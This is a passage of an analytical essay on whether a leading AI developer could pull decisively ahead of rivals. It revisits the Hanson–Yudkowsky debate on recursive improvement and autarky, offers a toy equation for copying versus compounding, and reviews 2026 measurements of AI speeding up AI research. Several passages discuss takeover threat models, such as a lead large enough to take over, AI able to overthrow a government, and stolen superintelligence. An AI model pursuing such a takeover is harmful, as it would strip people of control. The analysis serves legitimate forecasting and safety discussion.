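Measuring the lag backward from the follower's release can also make the follower seem closer to the leader than it is. Raschka gives a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released on 23 July 2024, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. But this lag only shows that GPT-4o scored at least as high as Llama, and it may have scored much higher. On a different set of tests, SemiAnalysis found that open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out in December, seven months after GPT-4o.

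These measures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that appears three months behind may be six months behind, unless it has an unreleased model of its own.

A small lag on a benchmark can also hide a large gap in power, because benchmarks compare individual models and don't measure how many copies each side can run. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model tomorrow, American companies could still run far more copies of their own.

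That imbalance makes the short Chinese lag surprising, since computing power explains most of the difference between models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and the lag alone cannot show which is right, because all of these factors would shorten it. Amazon owns more AI chips than most companies and could learn from the same published research, yet its best open model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. This suggests that distillation is not the only factor, and good engineering probably accounts for some of the difference.

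### When two laboratories find the same thing

A rival can match a leader's advance without a leak if it makes the same discovery itself. Hanson did not list independent discovery among his factors, though Yudkowsky's point about how differently the competitors are built comes close to it. Laboratories that train similar models on similar text should often get similar results.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in the theory of computing that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Anthropic's proof shows that, for an n-by-n grid, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker,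 with 5/4 in place of 4/3, but both bounds eventually outgrow every polynomial, which is enough to prove the conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that both proofs use a difficult kind of compression and end with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field.

Twelve days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

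These cases suggest that secrecy protects a leader less than Tyler supposed, but they do not show how long either company was ahead. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and released it only because Anthropic had moved first. The companies say they made the cryptography discoveries "in recent months" but are withholding the exact dates. Being the only party able to exploit such a weakness, even briefly, could be worth a great deal.

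The news leaked before the announcement, although the methods apparently did not. In *Every call*, a post from 27 November, Aaronson (2026) mentions rumours that the laboratories had broken cryptography now in use. Aaronson had no specific information but took the rumours seriously because many earlier ones about mathematical breakthroughs at the laboratories had proved correct. Such a rumour is useful to a rival even without details, since it suggests that a search would succeed. Details can also leak. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages in October through weaknesses in other companies' software.

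### Does expecting a race create one?

In a comment on "Friendliness Factors", Yudkowsky proposed that how much rivals share also depends on a factor he called "Shared Values / Smooth Payoffs". He argued that competitors share more when they want similar things and expect gradual rewards, and less when each hopes to win a single great prize first. He thought this was why Engelbart was more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate with each other.

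Hanson discussed the danger of such expectations in "Total Tech Wars" on 29 November 2008. Two days earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a state whose emulations were one day ahead of everyone else's. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, those emulations might make themselves a hundred thousand times faster within an hour. The state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick that made their own emulations ten times faster.

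Hanson replied that people can frame any big technology as a war, because some always gain more from it than others. A group that believes its opponents want total victory will stop sharing with them, and those opponents may then have to treat it the same way. In his view, a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does. But most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where the winners seldom use their gains to hurt anyone. He wanted people to stay open to evidence that others were preparing for total war, without starting one through careless talk.

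Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might itself spark violence, and preferred "winner take all". He argued that the technology decides whether there is a single winner, and described three possible landscapes:

- In a smooth landscape, nobody comes to dominate, even if the competitors share nothing.
- In a steep landscape, a competitor can pull ahead and dominate through compound growth if nobody shares, but sharing prevents this.
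- In a landscape with cliffs, competitors may share everything up to some moment, and then one of them makes a further discovery that lets it take over. A competitor might also stop sharing, keep watching what the others publish and build up a private lead.

Yudkowsky held that a race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only in the steep landscape, because sharing changes who wins only there. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky needed a very good argument that AI was so much more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and had not yet given one.

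Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky's landscapes concern whether one party could end up dominant, but the kind of war Hanson feared could happen without a winner. Even in a smooth landscape, people who wrongly expect a single winner may hide their work, skip precautions and attack one another. So Yudkowsky was too quick to limit self-fulfilling prophecies to the steep case.

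Relations between the United States and China have some of the features Hanson warned about. The US government has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and in September 2026 it publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the Reuters investigation, distillation is partly a way for China to offset those restrictions. Each side's response gives the other more reason for distrust. Yet Chinese companies still give away the weights of strong models, which they would be unlikely to do in a total war.

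Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share few of their methods, yet so far none has broken away from the others. In October 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models shared first place on Epoch's general index, and Google's was closer to them than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This fits either a smooth landscape or a steep one in which leaks, copying and parallel discovery take the place of sharing. We cannot tell the two apart while so much information about methods gets out.

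Steady progress so far also doesn't rule out a sudden jump later. The leading companies already do much of what Yudkowsky described, reading what others publish while keeping their own best methods private. None has yet pulled away from the rest this way, but one could if its private improvements began to produce further improvements faster than outsiders could copy them.

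## Whether a lead can feed its own growth

Yudkowsky called this possibility recursivity, and thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term. He doubted that AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams, and suspected that cumulative advantage was really several things that people should discuss separately.

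### What k measures

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 26 November 2008 in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He borrowed the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and used it to mean the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes.

An earlier post of his uses the example of a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run. A good compiler also makes the code faster. Suppose someone runs a compiler on its own code and it becomes 20% faster. If the extra speed helps it find more improvements, the total gain might rise to 24%, then to 24.8%, but it would never pass 25%. Each round adds a fifth as much as the round before, so k is 0.2, and the total is 20% divided by 1 − k. If k were above 1, each round would add more than the last, and growth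 would speed up until it hit an outside limit.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even when the work was making better tools. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50% gain mattered little unless it led to tools that produced further gains. He thought Engelbart's tools could not do that, for two reasons.

One reason was that most mental work goes unnoticed. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because a text editor doesn't improve the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences and arguments. The other reason was that nearly all the progress the team used came from outside. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50%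 more productive speeds up the total by 0.5%. Yudkowsky remarked that companies and universities routinely create obstacles that slow their own scientists by more than 10%, so nobody would notice such a gain.

Yudkowsky conceded that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to follow the UberTool plan, and he expected the same of any team whose progress relied on thousands or millions of human engineers. His argument depended entirely on the tool being a mind, because such a tool could take over more and more of the inventing that outsiders would otherwise do.

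Engelbart's failure does not support that case. Yudkowsky had explained why k was small for Engelbart, admittedly by "reading heavily between the lines" of a single paper, but he had not estimated k for an AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he returned to the problem and identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself.

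### How much a project can do for itself

Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" extended the argument of his post on Engelbart, published the day before. Computers have long helped people design better computers, yet no company or country has used that loop to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He attributed this to supply chains. A laboratory that announces a battery 50% better than any other still needs someone to manufacture it cheaply, and most such announcements come to nothing. If every army could rebuild its weapons within minutes to use the new battery, the same announcement could start an international crisis.

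Yudkowsky's main example was advanced nanotechnology, meaning tiny factories that could build almost anything from raw materials, including more factories. He guessed that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because they would have no chip factories to make more. Someone given a nanofactory and a library of designs might manage it. He concluded that when a project contains more of its own supply chain and research, its improvements build on one another faster and the race becomes less stable, even if everyone starts level.

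Yudkowsky illustrates this with states whose emulations think 10,000 times as fast as people. One state discovers how to make its emulations 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. Fifty minutes at 10,000 times human speed is about 347 days of thinking. Yudkowsky rounds this to a year but then writes of an "extra half year", probably because the improvement gives the leader about 174 days of thinking that its rivals do not get. If the emulations use that time to find two more improvements of the same size, the leader is still 2.25 times as fast as its rivals when they obtain the original improvement.

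Yudkowsky allowed that such a world could be stable. If each group got most of its research from other groups, he wrote, a 50% advantage would not build up much. He could also imagine nanotechnology arriving smoothly, with machines that made 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, so that no country gained a sudden military advantage.

Hanson replied the same day with "Dreams of Autarky", extracts from an essay he had written in 1999. He thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. For example, they imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, though colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants those. For a local takeover, a small group would have to be able to keep making, by itself, all the advances that progress in some area depends on, and progress in that area alone would have to be enough to take over almost everything.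 Hanson wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade do too, and remain far more capable.

In the comments, Yudkowsky granted that automating one step helps only a little while people still control many others. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Hanson added that even highly automated production need not be local, since each group could automate a different part of the work and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own processors, although sending a task to a distant specialised machine would cost almost nothing. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing had probably each adapted well to present conditions, and questioned whether anyone knew in which direction those conditions would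 change.

AI developers now partly fit both Yudkowsky's picture and Hanson's. Their models do a growing share of their research, the work Yudkowsky thought mattered most. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from other companies, and research alone doesn't give them the factories to make their own.

### Copying against compounding

A simple equation brings these arguments together. It is only an illustration, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky wrote it:

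next period's lead = (1 + r − c) × lead + g

Here r is the growth that a lead gives itself, c is the share of the lead that rivals copy in each period, and g is what the leader gains on them through ordinary good work. Suppose g is 10 and c is 0.3, and the leader starts level with its rivals. The lead then grows as follows:

| Periods | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
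| 2 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 61 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 573 |

When r is 0.1, the lead settles at 50, where rivals copy 15 units each period and the leader adds 15 through ordinary work and the progress its lead makes possible. When r is 0.4, the lead grows at an increasing rate, without limit. The leaks and shared standards that Hanson describes raise c, while Yudkowsky's recursivity raises r, so they were in effect arguing over whether r would exceed c.

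The first two rows are nearly the same in every column, so a few periods of close competition are weak evidence about what comes later. A lead can be dangerous even if it stops growing. With r at 0.29, the lead would settle at 1,000, which might be more than enough for a takeover.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Researchers have begun to measure something related to r. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

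Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

- **Training compute.** Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power does not speed up, methods must improve about two to three times as fast as before.
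- **Experiments.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, getting two to three times the progress from labour alone takes the square of that, or about four to nine times the labour.
- **Harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace keeps rising.

Cotra's rough answer is a tenfold increase in research labour, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Neither number is k, but both are far larger than the 2% that Yudkowsky imagined for Engelbart's editor.

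The role of computing power is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and that counting this extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli's formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice the labour if computing power doubles too.

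A company with the best AI researchers can run more copies of them, but the copies and their experiments all need chips. If chips are the bottleneck, a lead in research ability produces less further growth, and a rival with worse AI researchers but more chips can keep up.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers how strong that bottleneck is. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, which Davidson attributes mostly to more labour, so the strictest view, that extra labour achieves little without extra computing, looks wrong. But computing could still become a bottleneck later, and Davidson thinks whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation "could go either way". METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points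 out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Human judgment could be another bottleneck. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to decide what is worth measuring, that work may be the slow tenth that limits overall progress.

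### Whether the leader gains more than its rivals

None of these studies measures r. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but r depends on how much more a leader speeds up than the companies behind it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use AI to work twice as fast, none gains a self-feeding advantage over the others. To estimate r, someone would need internal data from several companies to check whether the one furthest ahead was also speeding up the most.

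Companies seem to share much of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, and many companies soon had such models. The best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October 2026, after a year in which Anthropic roughly doubled its pace. If r were already well above c, some company would probably be pulling away by now, though an early lead looks much the same whichever is larger.

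Unreleased models could also hide a growing gap. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. An internal model helps only its owner, whereas some rivals can buy access to a public one.

Anthropic also has reason to keep c low, because it believes rivals could use details of how it speeds up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described this as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

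### Why a short lag matters more when progress is fast

Even if r stays below c, faster progress makes a given lag more valuable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of tasks a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take skilled humans, was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months.

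A lag in months converts into a gap in capability by raising 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time:

| Lag | Gap if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Gap if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |

At the current pace, a rival six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can. This ratio depends only on the doubling time, so it can be estimated even though the exact task lengths are quite uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. With a 10% change in either direction, the leader could still handle tasks between 2.9 and 3.6 times as long as the rival could.

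These gaps may be overstated for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If capability doubles more slowly in real work, a six-month lag produces a smaller gap there.

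Progress that speeds up for everyone raises g in the equation, because the same good work gains more ground on rivals. If g doubled from 10 to 20, the lead would still settle, but at 100 instead of 50. Fast progress alone therefore does not show that r exceeds c. It could even raise c, if rivals use their own AIs to copy the leader more quickly.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion leave the same question open. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Several companies could go through such an explosion together, so neither percentage is the chance that one of them takes over.

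A rival might also wait and steal the result. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during the explosion. Such a theft could immediately erase a lead, however high r had been. Hanson counted on leaks to make a race safer by keeping it close, but Christiano fears this one because the laboratories could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong.
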